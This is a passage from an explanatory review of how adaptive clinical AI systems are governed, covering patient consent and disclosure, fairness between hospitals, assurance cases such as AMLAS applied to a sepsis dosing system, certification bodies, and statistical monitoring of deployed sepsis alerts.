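Sparrow and colleagues reply that the name "learning health system" does not remove the need for oversight. Ruth Faden and others who defend learning health systems want the level of oversight to depend on an activity's risks and benefits, whether or not it counts as research. An AI system that can acquire a dangerous error from new data would need a good deal of oversight by that standard too.

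Quality improvement is a narrower category of projects that use data to improve care in a particular place. Many hospitals let such projects skip research ethics review. The authors accept that this label looks more plausible if a system learns only from one hospital's patients in order to improve care there. They still oppose using it for adaptive systems generally, because the learning carries risks and often serves patients elsewhere. They also reject a comparison with surgical innovation, which often falls outside research rules, because a surgeon tries a new operation in the hope of helping the patient being treated, while patients rarely benefit from having their own data used for training.

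Faden's approach seems the best way to settle this because it directs effort to the changes that could hurt someone. A committee could quickly approve a small recalibration with good test results but require a proper study of a retrained model that decides who gets intensive care. The authors' final suggestion would work in much the same way. A few devices would keep learning under research rules, and the maker would then release the results to everyone else as a tested, locked version, which is close to what regulators require now. Other patients would wait longer for improvements but avoid most of the learning devices' mistakes.

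### What a patient can agree to

Doctors do not usually tell patients which tools they used to reach a recommendation. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore think that an adaptive system which only advises the doctor is unlikely to raise new problems of consent. But when a system helps to deliver treatment, as in robotic surgery or, hypothetically, AI-guided radiotherapy, they think patients may need to know that it could develop a bias or suddenly lose something it had learned.

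General information about an AI product may not be enough for informed consent. The same product may pose different risks to a patient who returns to the same clinic after a year, or who moves to a hospital with its own locally trained copy. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that the manufacturer may be unable to state the risks of a particular copy.

For example, suppose a patient agrees to 20 sessions of radiotherapy over four weeks, and the software that helps to aim the beam is due for an update after the tenth. If the patient consented only to the version in use on the first day, the clinic has to ask again or delay the update. The patient could instead consent to any version the clinic uses, but that would include later versions that nobody can yet describe.

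The clinic could instead ask the patient to agree to a process for updating the software, with limits. It would explain that the software may change, that staff test each version before using it, and that they will ask for consent again if a new version adds a serious risk or alters the choice between treatments. The clinic could also finish each patient's course of treatment with the version used at the start, unless that version proved unsafe. Patients can reasonably leave the details to experts, as they do with the maintenance of the machine, so this consent is meaningful as long as the clinic does the tests.

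Letting patients refuse also has a drawback, because it can leave the data incomplete. Yamamoto, Ibuki and Nakazawa (2024), in *The Fine Balance Between Complete Data Integrity in Medical Adaptive Machine Learning*, raise this conflict between complete data and the protection of participants. If older patients refused more often than younger ones, the model would learn less about them and might become less accurate for them.

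### Whether doctors have to disclose that they use AI

A patient might want to know about an AI system even if consent law does not require the doctor to mention it. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose.

- **Risk:** AI brings risks of its own, such as cyberattacks, and patients should know about risks.
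- **Rights:** patients may have a right to refuse AI in their care, which they cannot use if nobody tells them about it.
- **Materiality:** many patients would consider the use of AI important to their decision.
- **Autonomy:** patients cannot properly decide for themselves without this information.

Hatherley also warns that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by helping those who use an AI system badly to avoid accountability. For example, a hospital might respond to a complaint about a missed diagnosis by pointing out that the patient had signed a form disclosing the use of AI.

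Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) share this concern in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. London is the philosopher who defended tested accuracy over explanation. The paper contrasts a chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment with a sepsis alert built into the hospital's records. A patient can decline the chatbot, but usually neither the patient nor the doctor can opt out of the alert. Telling the patient about the alert does not lower the standard of accuracy the hospital owes them.

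The case for openness about AI rests partly on trust. *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* (Ellertson and Sharp, 2025) warns that patients may take secrecy as disrespectful or self-interested. DataEthics' *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment* quotes a member of the Danish National Center for Ethics who believes that disclosure protects patients from harm, promotes autonomy and increases trust. The article supports disclosure mainly for serious medical decisions. *Machine learning applications in healthcare and the role of informed consent* (Lorenzini, Shaw and colleagues) argues that whether patients should be told depends on the context, and that ethics and practicality are less opposed than they seem.

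Separating telling patients about AI from asking their permission would resolve much of this disagreement. A hospital can publish a list of its AI systems and answer questions about them truthfully without getting a signature for each system. It should ask permission where the patient has a real choice, as with the chatbot, or where the system delivers the treatment. Hatherley's warning is a good reason not to treat a signature as a defence, but a weak reason not to tell patients, because a rule can require disclosure without accepting it as an excuse.

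In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. The EU AI Act will require organisations to inform people when a system listed in Annex III, such as one used for emergency triage, helps to make decisions about them. Neither law requires anyone to tell patients that the system has changed since their last visit. That information would be useless to most patients, and it is more important that their doctor has it.

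### Fairness between hospitals

If hospitals train their own copies of a model, patients at some of them may get a worse one. If every hospital uses the same version, it may suit some hospitals badly. With invented figures for three hospitals, and assuming the same rate of false alerts throughout, the share of sepsis cases detected might be:

| Hospital | Cases a year | Current version | Each hospital retrains its own copy | One version trained on all three |
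|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large city hospital | 900 | 80% | 88% | 86% |
| Small rural hospital with similar patients | 50 | 80% | 76% | 86% |
| Cancer hospital with unusual patients | 50 | 80% | 84% | 70% |
| Cases detected | | 800 | 872 | 852 |

Local training helps the cancer hospital, whose patients differ from everyone else's, but the rural hospital has too few cases to learn from. The rural hospital benefits from a shared version, but that version harms the cancer hospital, a problem researchers call aggregation bias. Hatherley and Sparrow add that a local copy may stop improving while others get better, until it is effectively obsolete. They also note that local training can help minorities whom the original data left out.

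They regard the choice as an ethical and political one between the interests of dominant and marginalised groups. That is true if every hospital has to follow the same policy. Otherwise, each hospital in the example could use the version that works best for its own patients, and together they would detect 877 cases. But the rural hospital might need several years of records to be confident in its choice, because with 50 cases, its estimate of 86% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

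Sparrow and colleagues also object that, if continuous learning is research, a cancer hospital that contributes data to shared training is asking its patients to take part in a study that will make care worse for people like them. In their view, this comes close to using people merely as a means. The objection is serious if the update is automatic, but much weaker if the hospital is allowed to contribute data and keep the old version.

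A gap between hospitals is easier to justify when the weaker hospital is no worse off than before. It would make little sense to hold back a better model from the city hospital just because the rural hospital had not improved. A fall from 80% to 76% is harder to justify, because patients are worse off than before and their hospital may not notice.

Many hospitals have no such model. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 83.8% of metropolitan hospitals used machine learning in their record systems in 2023 and 2024, compared with 61.3% elsewhere. Larger hospitals were also more likely to use it. The study does not show whether patients did better as a result. Rules that only large hospitals have the resources to follow would probably widen the gap in adoption.

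### The Canadian report

In 2022 CADTH, which then assessed drugs and devices for Canada's health services, published a report by Smith and Severn on continuously learning devices. Canada had not authorised any such device, so they had none to assess. They described how regulators and health technology assessment agencies were preparing for these devices. They relied on a limited search of literature up to October 2021 rather than a systematic review.

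In a 2019 survey of members of the Global Digital Health Partnership, a group of governments and health agencies, 81% reported that nobody was regulating continuously learning AI for clinical use. Health technology assessment agencies had no agreed method for assessing it either. Some published frameworks covered only locked systems, and others did not mention continuous learning.

Smith and Severn found the most specific ideas in France and England. The French agency asked companies to justify their choice of training data and state how often the system would update. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, had excluded adaptive algorithms from its 2021 standards of evidence. In an April 2022 draft, it proposed that the company and the evaluator agree in advance on how often the company would report changes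 in performance, which measures it would use and which patient groups the reports would cover.

They expected the first assessments to set a pattern for later ones, although data on effectiveness and cost would probably be scarce. They also thought that responsibility for a system that learns from local data might shift from the manufacturer towards the health service using it. Hospitals that retrain their own copies of products that regulators regard as locked are now in roughly this position, so the prediction has held up well.

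The report is more dated on regulation. It describes Health Canada's plan to put adaptive devices on a special pathway for products that do not fit existing rules. In 2025, however, the department issued guidance that lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in an ordinary application, as in the United States.

### Ways to renew an assessment

Reviewers could keep an assessment current in four ways.

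| Proposal | Where people have tried it | What it requires of a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Research ethics review, EU device certificates | Reviewing every system on schedule, whether or not it has changed |
| Review after specified changes | Research ethics review, device regulation | Deciding in advance which changes count, then responding quickly |
| Living assessment | HTA, in part | Reading new results regularly and revising the conclusion |
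| Lifecycle governance | Only in parts | Following a system from development until the hospital withdraws it |

An expiry date is easy to administer and does not depend on anyone reporting a change. American ethics boards used to have to review every continuing study at least once a year, but since 2019 federal rules have not required this for most low-risk studies. A European device certificate lasts at most five years, and the Commission's December 2025 proposal would replace that limit with periodic reviews. Fixed dates suit systems that decline slowly, but they would not have helped with the breast-screening system whose recalls tripled after a scanner update.

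Reviews triggered by specified changes save work when nothing has changed. Researchers already have to get a committee's approval before they change a study, except to remove an immediate danger. But these reviews depend on someone telling the committee about the change. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that makers had reported updating only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices with new data. If that figure reflects how rarely makers retrain their products, committees would have little to review, but if makers retrain more often than they report, committees would miss most of the changes they were meant to review. An unannounced change to a hosted language model would not trigger a review either.

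In a living assessment, reviewers keep adding results and revise their conclusion when the evidence changes. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes such a framework for diagnostic and prognostic devices. NICE has tried something similar but less continuous. In January 2025, it allowed NHS hospitals to use four AI products that look for fractures on X-rays while the hospitals collected more evidence for a later review. An agency can do this for a few important products but would struggle with hundreds, and a national average could still hide a copy that performs badly at one hospital.

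*From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) proposes a "True Lifecycle Approach" covering research and development, market approval and use in practice. Solaiman criticises existing lifecycle schemes, including one from the World Health Organization, for concentrating on the product and neglecting the patient, who should know their rights and where to complain. The proposal draws on separate developments in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but no country has implemented all of it. It would close the gaps between the bodies that now review a system at different stages. However, it requires hospitals to have someone who can oversee systems in use, and Solaiman reports that most have no AI committee.

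Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, explain how hospitals can adapt their existing quality assurance methods to AI. Kenneth Iserson, quoted by Kusterbeck, says hospital ethicists should find out which AI systems are in use and how much clinicians know about them, then check the systems for bias and help to resolve cases where clinicians disagree with an AI system's output. Most ethicists could not test a model for bias themselves, so they would need help from a statistician and someone who knows the hospital's data.

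The most practical arrangement is probably to review a system after specified changes and to give each approval an expiry date in case nobody reports a change. An approval for a sepsis alert could name the version, the range of thresholds and the wards it covers. A new version or a new laboratory analyser would reopen the review, and the approval would lapse after a year unless somebody confirmed that nothing important had changed.

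The workload would be manageable for a large hospital. If it had 60 AI systems and a full review of each took 20 hours, reviewing them all every year would take 1,200 hours, most of one person's working year. If 15 systems changed enough to need a full review and the other 45 needed a two-hour check, the total would be 390 hours. A small hospital could share a committee with its neighbours, as long as the committee looked at each hospital's own results before renewing an approval there.

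## Assurance cases: setting out the argument that a system is acceptable

When a committee reviews the sepsis alert again after an update, it needs to know which of its earlier reasons for approval still hold. If those reasons are scattered through test reports and minutes, nobody may be able to tell. An assurance case puts them in one place, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. A safety case is an assurance case that deals only with safety.

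Assurance cases come from engineering. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*). In health care, NHS standards in England require a clinical safety case for health software from both the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys it, and the FDA recommends one for infusion pumps.

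### The parts of a case

The main claim is a statement that a reviewer can dispute, such as "version 1 of the sepsis alert, with a threshold of 0.2, is acceptably safe for adults on this hospital's medical wards". The context specifies which patients and wards the claim covers, how common sepsis is there and what nurses do when an alert arrives. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and explains why these, if true, would support it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result, and usually depends on an assumption, which the team accepts without proof. A defeater is a reason that would overturn a claim.

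For the sepsis alert, the argument might be that the system is acceptable if it finds enough cases early enough, if staff can act on its alerts, and if they notice when it stops working. With invented results:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| It detects at least 70% of sepsis cases | It detected 200 of 250 cases among 2,500 local admissions | Next year's patients resemble these | The evidence fails, because it concerns the old parameters |
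| It does so before doctors suspect sepsis | It still detected 180 when testers ignored scores from after the first antibiotic or test order | The times in the record are right | The evidence fails, because the new model may rely more on doctors' orders |
| Nurses can respond within 30 minutes | They did so for 92% of alerts in a month's trial | Staffing and the number of alerts stay the same | The evidence holds only if the new version sends about as many alerts |
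| Staff notice if the laboratory feed stops | A warning appeared when engineers disconnected it | Nobody has changed the warning software | The evidence holds if the inputs and interface are the same |

Retraining a model can sharply increase the number of alerts, as it did with the demonstration model that Afdideh and colleagues built. A trial of how quickly nurses responded to the old version would then be weak evidence of how they would cope with the new one. This evidence about nurses is the easiest to overlook, because retraining the model does not change the ward itself.

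A defeater can challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. If the alert missed half of all cases last month, the first claim is probably false. If some of the 2,500 test patients were also in the training data, the claim may still be true, but the evidence for it is bad. If all 250 patients with sepsis came from surgical wards, the result could be accurate and still not support a claim about medical wards.

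### AMLAS stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. The method has six stages, and the team finishes each one by filling in a template for that part of the argument.

1. Scoping. The team starts from the harm the whole system could do and works out how the model could contribute. For a sepsis alert, the main harm is that a patient deteriorates unnoticed. If nurses also check every patient regularly, the model may not need to catch as much.
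2. Safety requirements. The team turns these concerns into measurable targets for the model. They must cover performance, such as the share of cases detected, and robustness, such as how well the model works when a blood result is missing.
3. Data. The team decides what data it needs and checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney injury whose training data were 93.6% male.
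4. Learning. The developers train several models, choose one and record why.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never seen. They deliberately include difficult cases, because the aim is to find where the model breaks.
6. Deployment. The team connects the model to the rest of the system, tests it in realistic conditions, and plans how the system will cope with wrong outputs and with assumptions that stop being true.

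Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage to be repeated for every update. A retrained model also needs new verification, since the old results are for a different model.

The method takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so a team could follow every stage and still be working to requirements that are too weak. It is also written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. A continuously learning system would keep replacing the model that the team had verified.

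### The AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the research system that recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Doctors disagree about the right doses, so the researchers had no correct answers to test against. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four decisions that are usually dangerous, and looked for these decisions at 984,269 points in the records of intensive care patients in Boston.

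| Hazard | Times a patient was at risk | How often doctors made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid, and no drug to raise blood pressure, when pressure is low | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of the drug when pressure is already high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum rate of fluid when pressure is normal and the patient has probably had too much | 9,409 | 37% |

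The AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than the doctors for three of the hazards. For the third hazard in the table, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers then retrained the system. The original training rewarded decisions after which patients survived for 90 days, and the new training also deducted 30 points for each hazardous decision. In total, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

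The study is useful for showing how a safety requirement can change a model, but it is weak evidence that the AI Clinician is safe. The totals come from the training data, so they are not the independent verification that AMLAS requires. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether patients had worse outcomes after decisions labelled unsafe, and they left out the data management and deployment stages. They describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

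The retrained system still recommended thousands of hazardous decisions. Nagendran and colleagues explain that the AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups before suggesting a dose, which may be one reason. If a group contains patients on both sides of a blood-pressure limit, no single dose will suit all of them. The developers could add a separate rule that blocks the four decisions, but that would also block them when a doctor had a good reason to make them. Some patients with bleeding around the brain, for example, need unusually high blood pressure.

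These tests also cannot catch errors caused by missing information. The patient with fluid overload mentioned earlier is at risk because electronic records miss some of the fluid a patient loses, as *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* explains. The researchers used the same kind of records to look for hazards. Evidence from live care has been slow to arrive. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective.

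### Explanations as evidence

Festor and colleagues also used Shapley values to identify which patients received the supposedly unsafe decisions. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill in other ways, which suggests that some doctors had decided to tolerate it. The explanation therefore gave reason to doubt how the hazard had been defined.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) gives explanations a formal place in a safety case. Its example is a model that helps doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. An explanation might support the claim that the model relies on clinically sensible measurements, but the paper concludes that explanations are not enough to establish safety. The team making the safety case also has to produce new explanations after each update, because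 the updated model may rely on different measurements.

Explanations are probably more useful for finding defeaters than for supporting claims. A sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that a system works properly, since some saliency maps looked much the same after researchers had destroyed what the network had learned. But if an explanation suggests that a sepsis score depends mainly on antibiotic orders, the team has a specific problem to investigate. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explanations part of the NHS's existing safety process. The work involved no human participants, so it is not yet known whether safety officers would catch more faults this way.

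### Turning ethical principles into claims

Porter and colleagues extend assurance cases from safety to ethics. The main claim in their argument is that a system's use is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. They support it with claims based on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respecting autonomy. Transparency plays a supporting role because people need information to judge the other claims. Their example is a hypothetical robot taxi service, but the same pattern of argument would fit a sepsis alert.

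| Principle | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Patients with sepsis do better | Deaths with and without the alert | Other improvements in care explain the difference |
| Harm | False alerts rarely lead to needless antibiotics | Prescriptions after false alerts | The audit left out night shifts |
| Autonomy | Clinicians can overrule the alert | How often they reject wrong alerts in practice cases | Managers reprimand people who dismiss alerts |
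| Justice | Patients and staff share the benefits and burdens fairly | Missed cases and workload for each group | Most missed cases are in patients with kidney disease |

The team considers justice last but gives it the most weight. They list who benefits, who bears the risks and whose autonomy the system limits, then look for unacceptable combinations. For example, no group may bear risks without benefiting, and a group that benefits very little must receive something more in return. Finally, specialists and representatives of the people affected discuss the remaining trade-offs and adjust the plan until they can all endorse it.

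Claims about benefit and harm can be tested and challenged like any other clinical claim. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. This supports a claim of benefit, but the study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, so clinicians may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save.

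Evidence about fairness isn't enough to determine what is fair. Suppose an update raises the share of sepsis cases detected from 80% to 86% in most patients but lowers it from 80% to 70% in those with kidney disease. Patients with kidney disease still benefit compared with having no alert, so they do not bear only risk, but they only lose compared with the previous version. The hospital has to decide which comparison matters, and it can't resolve that by further testing. Still, a committee can properly debate these figures, which it can't do with a statement that the system "promotes equity".

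Porter and colleagues admit that they have not defined how to measure many of these things, including limits on autonomy and non-physical harms. Kaas, Porter and colleagues made some progress in *Ethics in conversation* (2023), where they began applying the pattern to Dora, an automated system that telephones patients. Their interim findings included unexpected risks to clinicians, particularly to their autonomy. This modestly supports the method, because a list of principles written only to justify the product would probably not have revealed those risks.

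### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case written before launch can become outdated, like any other assessment. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes linking the case's claims and assumptions to data from the system in use, so that a change in the data prompts someone to re-examine the argument. The paper uses an example from aviation.

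In the sepsis case, the hospital could link the assumption about next year's patients to a quarterly count of sepsis cases. If sepsis became much rarer, a larger share of alerts would be false, and the hospital would need to review the claim about nurses' responses. If the model version changed, the hospital would need to review the claims marked in the table but would not have to repeat the test of the laboratory feed. It would still need reliable alarms and someone with the authority to act on them.

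This is easier to design than to run, because software can flag that a result belongs to an old version, but a person has to judge whether the result still supports the claim. Hawkins and colleagues include a claim that the model will keep meeting its safety requirements in use, but leave it to other guidance to detail how to support that claim.

### Independent assurance bodies

A developer that writes its own assurance case has a stake in its conclusion. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues proposed that independent laboratories in the United States should evaluate health AI. Several of the group were leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, which later drafted rules for certifying such laboratories.

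In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published voluntary guidance in which they ask health care organisations to test AI tools locally, monitor them and report safety problems confidentially. A certification followed, which *AI Roundup* (Shroff, 2026) lists among the developments of June 2026. In August, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). Another accreditor, URAC, gave its first three health AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

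PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) describes another CHAI project, which aims to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI.

Certifying a health system differs from approving an assurance case. Certification can show that the organisation manages AI sensibly, and it doesn't lapse whenever a model changes. But a certified hospital may still run a poor sepsis alert, and a patient's family would learn nothing from the certificate about the version used in the patient's care.

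### Criticisms and replies

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

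The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One response is the method in Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), which bases confidence in a claim on how many reasons for doubting it the team has found and ruled out. This is an improvement, but a team can still fill its list with doubts that are easy to rule out. A hospital would do better to give the job of finding reasons for doubt to someone who gains nothing if the system goes live.

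Safety cases can require a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that AMLAS requires. Sujan, Habli, Kelly and colleagues reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016) and noted complaints that safety cases had encouraged box-ticking. They suggest that health care should use safety cases to bring risks into the open instead of to prove to a regulator that a system is safe enough. That seems right for hospitals, though a regulator will still want to know whether the risks are acceptable.

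Independent bodies have conflicts of interest too. Large technology companies belong to CHAI, and in 2024 Republican members of the US House of Representatives objected that such companies could influence the assessment of their competitors' products. CHAI's draft rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps but doesn't remove the incentive to please a paying customer, and hospitals also pay the Joint Commission to assess them. Publishing the full assurance case, including unresolved doubts, would let outsiders check the assessor's work.

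For a small hospital, the main problem is cost. The developer could write the shared parts of the case, and each hospital could add details of its own patients, threshold and staffing. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, Olsen (2026) reports that the Joint Commission's leaders say their certification should also work for small rural clinics. Hackensack Meridian, the first health system to earn it, is large and, as Hughes reports, had been refining its AI governance for years, so its success doesn't show whether the certification would work for those clinics.

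There is also little evidence that any of this improves patients' health. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), compared ordinary hospital accreditation with inspection by state agencies. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, but the difference did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Readmissions for these conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, but hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organisations. Nobody has shown that an AI certificate does more, though it might, since it concerns a newer and less familiar risk.

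Researchers could cheaply test whether assurance cases help reviewers find faults. They could plant faults in the documents for a fictional sepsis alert, such as including patients from the training data in the test set or reporting a result from an old version of the alert. Half the hospital reviewers would receive an assurance case, and the other half would receive an ordinary technical report with the same information. If the reviewers with the assurance case found no more faults than the others, hospitals would have little reason to pay for one.

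## Monitoring a system after deployment

The assurance case for a sepsis alert relies on somebody noticing promptly when the alert stops working. The hospital or the developer therefore has to measure the alert's performance regularly, compare the results with limits set in advance, and know what to do when a result crosses a limit.

### What to measure

| Signal | When it is available | For a sepsis alert | What it can miss |
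|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | This month's lactate values compared with last year's | A change in what the values mean for the patient |
| Outputs | At once | Alerts per 100 admissions | Whether the alerts are right |
| Overrides | Within hours | Share of alerts that doctors dismiss | Errors that doctors make too |
| Accuracy | After diagnosis | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Cases that nobody diagnosed |
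| Calibration | After diagnosis | Whether 20% of patients with a score of 0.2 develop sepsis | Poor ranking of patients |
| Subgroup results | After many diagnoses | Missed cases in patients with kidney disease | Changes in groups nobody thought to check |
| Patient outcomes | Weeks to years | Deaths from sepsis | Whether the alert made the difference |

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* adds missing data, staff response times and safety events to this list. Each signal is ambiguous on its own. For example, doctors may dismiss more alerts because the model has got worse or because they are tired of alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that overall accuracy can hide a decline at one hospital, with one generation of equipment or in one group of patients.

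The frozen model in the Australian emergency department kept ranking patients well while its calibration got worse. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) simulated a risk model over 12 months as the outcome's frequency gradually changed. The AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but after the fourth month the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 2 percentage points to 12. A hospital tracking only the AUROC would have missed the problem, which tracking calibration would have revealed by the sixth month.

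### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Input checks give the earliest warning because they don't require a diagnosis. One common check is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a single measurement in two groups of patients.

1. Collect the lactate values of, say, 5,000 patients from the time the hospital approved the alert and 500 recent patients.
2. For every possible lactate value, work out the share of each group at or below it.
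3. Find the value where the two shares differ most. If 70% of the earlier patients but only 62% of the recent ones had a lactate of 2 or less, and no other value gives a wider gap, the result is 0.08.
4. Compare this gap with the largest that chance alone would usually produce.

For groups of *n* and *m* patients and a false-positive rate of α, the limit in the last step is approximately

√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

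With α at 5%, the limit here is 0.064, so the test counts the lactate values as changed.

AEGIS, the demonstration system built by Afdideh and colleagues, monitors 34 measurements. If the test on each measurement had a 5% chance of a false positive, a hospital where nothing had changed would get an average of 1.7 false positives per batch of patients. If the measurements were independent, 83% of batches would have at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving about 0.15% each, which keeps the chance of any false positive in a batch at 5% or less.

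The correction makes real changes harder to find. The limit for lactate rises to 0.089, so the gap of 0.08 no longer counts. Small batches make this worse:

| Recent patients, compared with 5,000 earlier ones | Gap needed at 5% | Gap needed at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

With a very large batch, such as 100,000 recent patients, a gap of 0.03 would count as a change even if it made no difference to anyone's care.

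### Adding up small shortfalls

A system's performance may decline so slowly that no single month's results cause concern. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can detect this by adding up small shortfalls until their total is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose 50 patients a month have sepsis and the alert normally misses 10. Each month, staff take the number of missed cases, subtract the expected 10 and an allowance of 1 for ordinary variation, and add the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

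new total = max(0, old total + missed cases − 10 − 1)

They investigate if the total exceeds 8.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 11 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The chart raises an alarm in month 7, although no single month looks remarkable. Even an unchanged alert would miss 14 or more cases about one month in nine. With these settings, the hospital would get a false alarm roughly once in four or five years and would take about five months on average to detect a lasting rise to 13 missed cases a month. Lowering the limit would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

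### Late outcomes, treated patients and small groups

The chart works only if staff know how many cases the alert missed. For sepsis, they can find out within days, provided someone also reviews the records of patients who triggered no alert. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days takes at least a month to check, and QRISK3, the British heart-disease score, takes ten years. By then the result may apply to a version that nobody uses any more. In the meantime, the developer can watch the inputs and compare the number of early events, such as heart attacks in the first year, with the number expected in that time.

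Treatment distorts monitoring as well as the records used for retraining. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a readmission model. If patients with high scores get more follow-up care, estimates of the model's AUROC or accuracy that ignore this will be biased.

Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain that the remaining patients mostly have low scores, so a standard chart may raise too many false alarms. They propose a CUSUM chart with an alarm limit that changes over time. Their simulations also show that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has got worse. Suppose 100 patients a month get a high score, and the monitoring team needs data on 200 untreated patients from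 this group to judge those scores. Collecting the data takes five months if doctors treat 60% of the group, but 40 months if they treat 95%.

Another correction gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. If doctors treat 80 of 100 similar patients, each of the other 20 counts five times. This method assumes that the records contain the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others. If doctors left the 20 untreated because they looked well in ways the records don't show, the correction will make the model seem to overestimate risk. A model's influence on treatment can also change, so *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests testing for that influence repeatedly.

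A decline in a system's performance is harder to detect in small groups of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 110 patients with sepsis. With 50 a month, it would have enough in just over two months. If only five of those 50 have kidney disease, it would need nearly two years to detect the same fall in that group. Hospitals could pool their results, but only if they run the same version of the system. A hospital could also accept more false alarms for groups in which a missed case is especially dangerous.

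### Withholding the score from some patients

The cleanest way to find out what would happen without a score is to withhold it for some patients. These patients make up the hold-out sets described earlier, which supply retraining records that the score hasn't affected. If the patients are chosen at random, comparing them with the rest also shows whether patients do better when their doctors see the score. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the patients.

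| Who goes without the score | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random | They represent everyone | Nobody asks them, and their doctors lack information that others have |
| Everyone at hospitals or in areas chosen at random | Patients in the same place get the same care | Care depends on where people live, and the chosen places may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Patients agree to it | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may be less accurate for everyone else |

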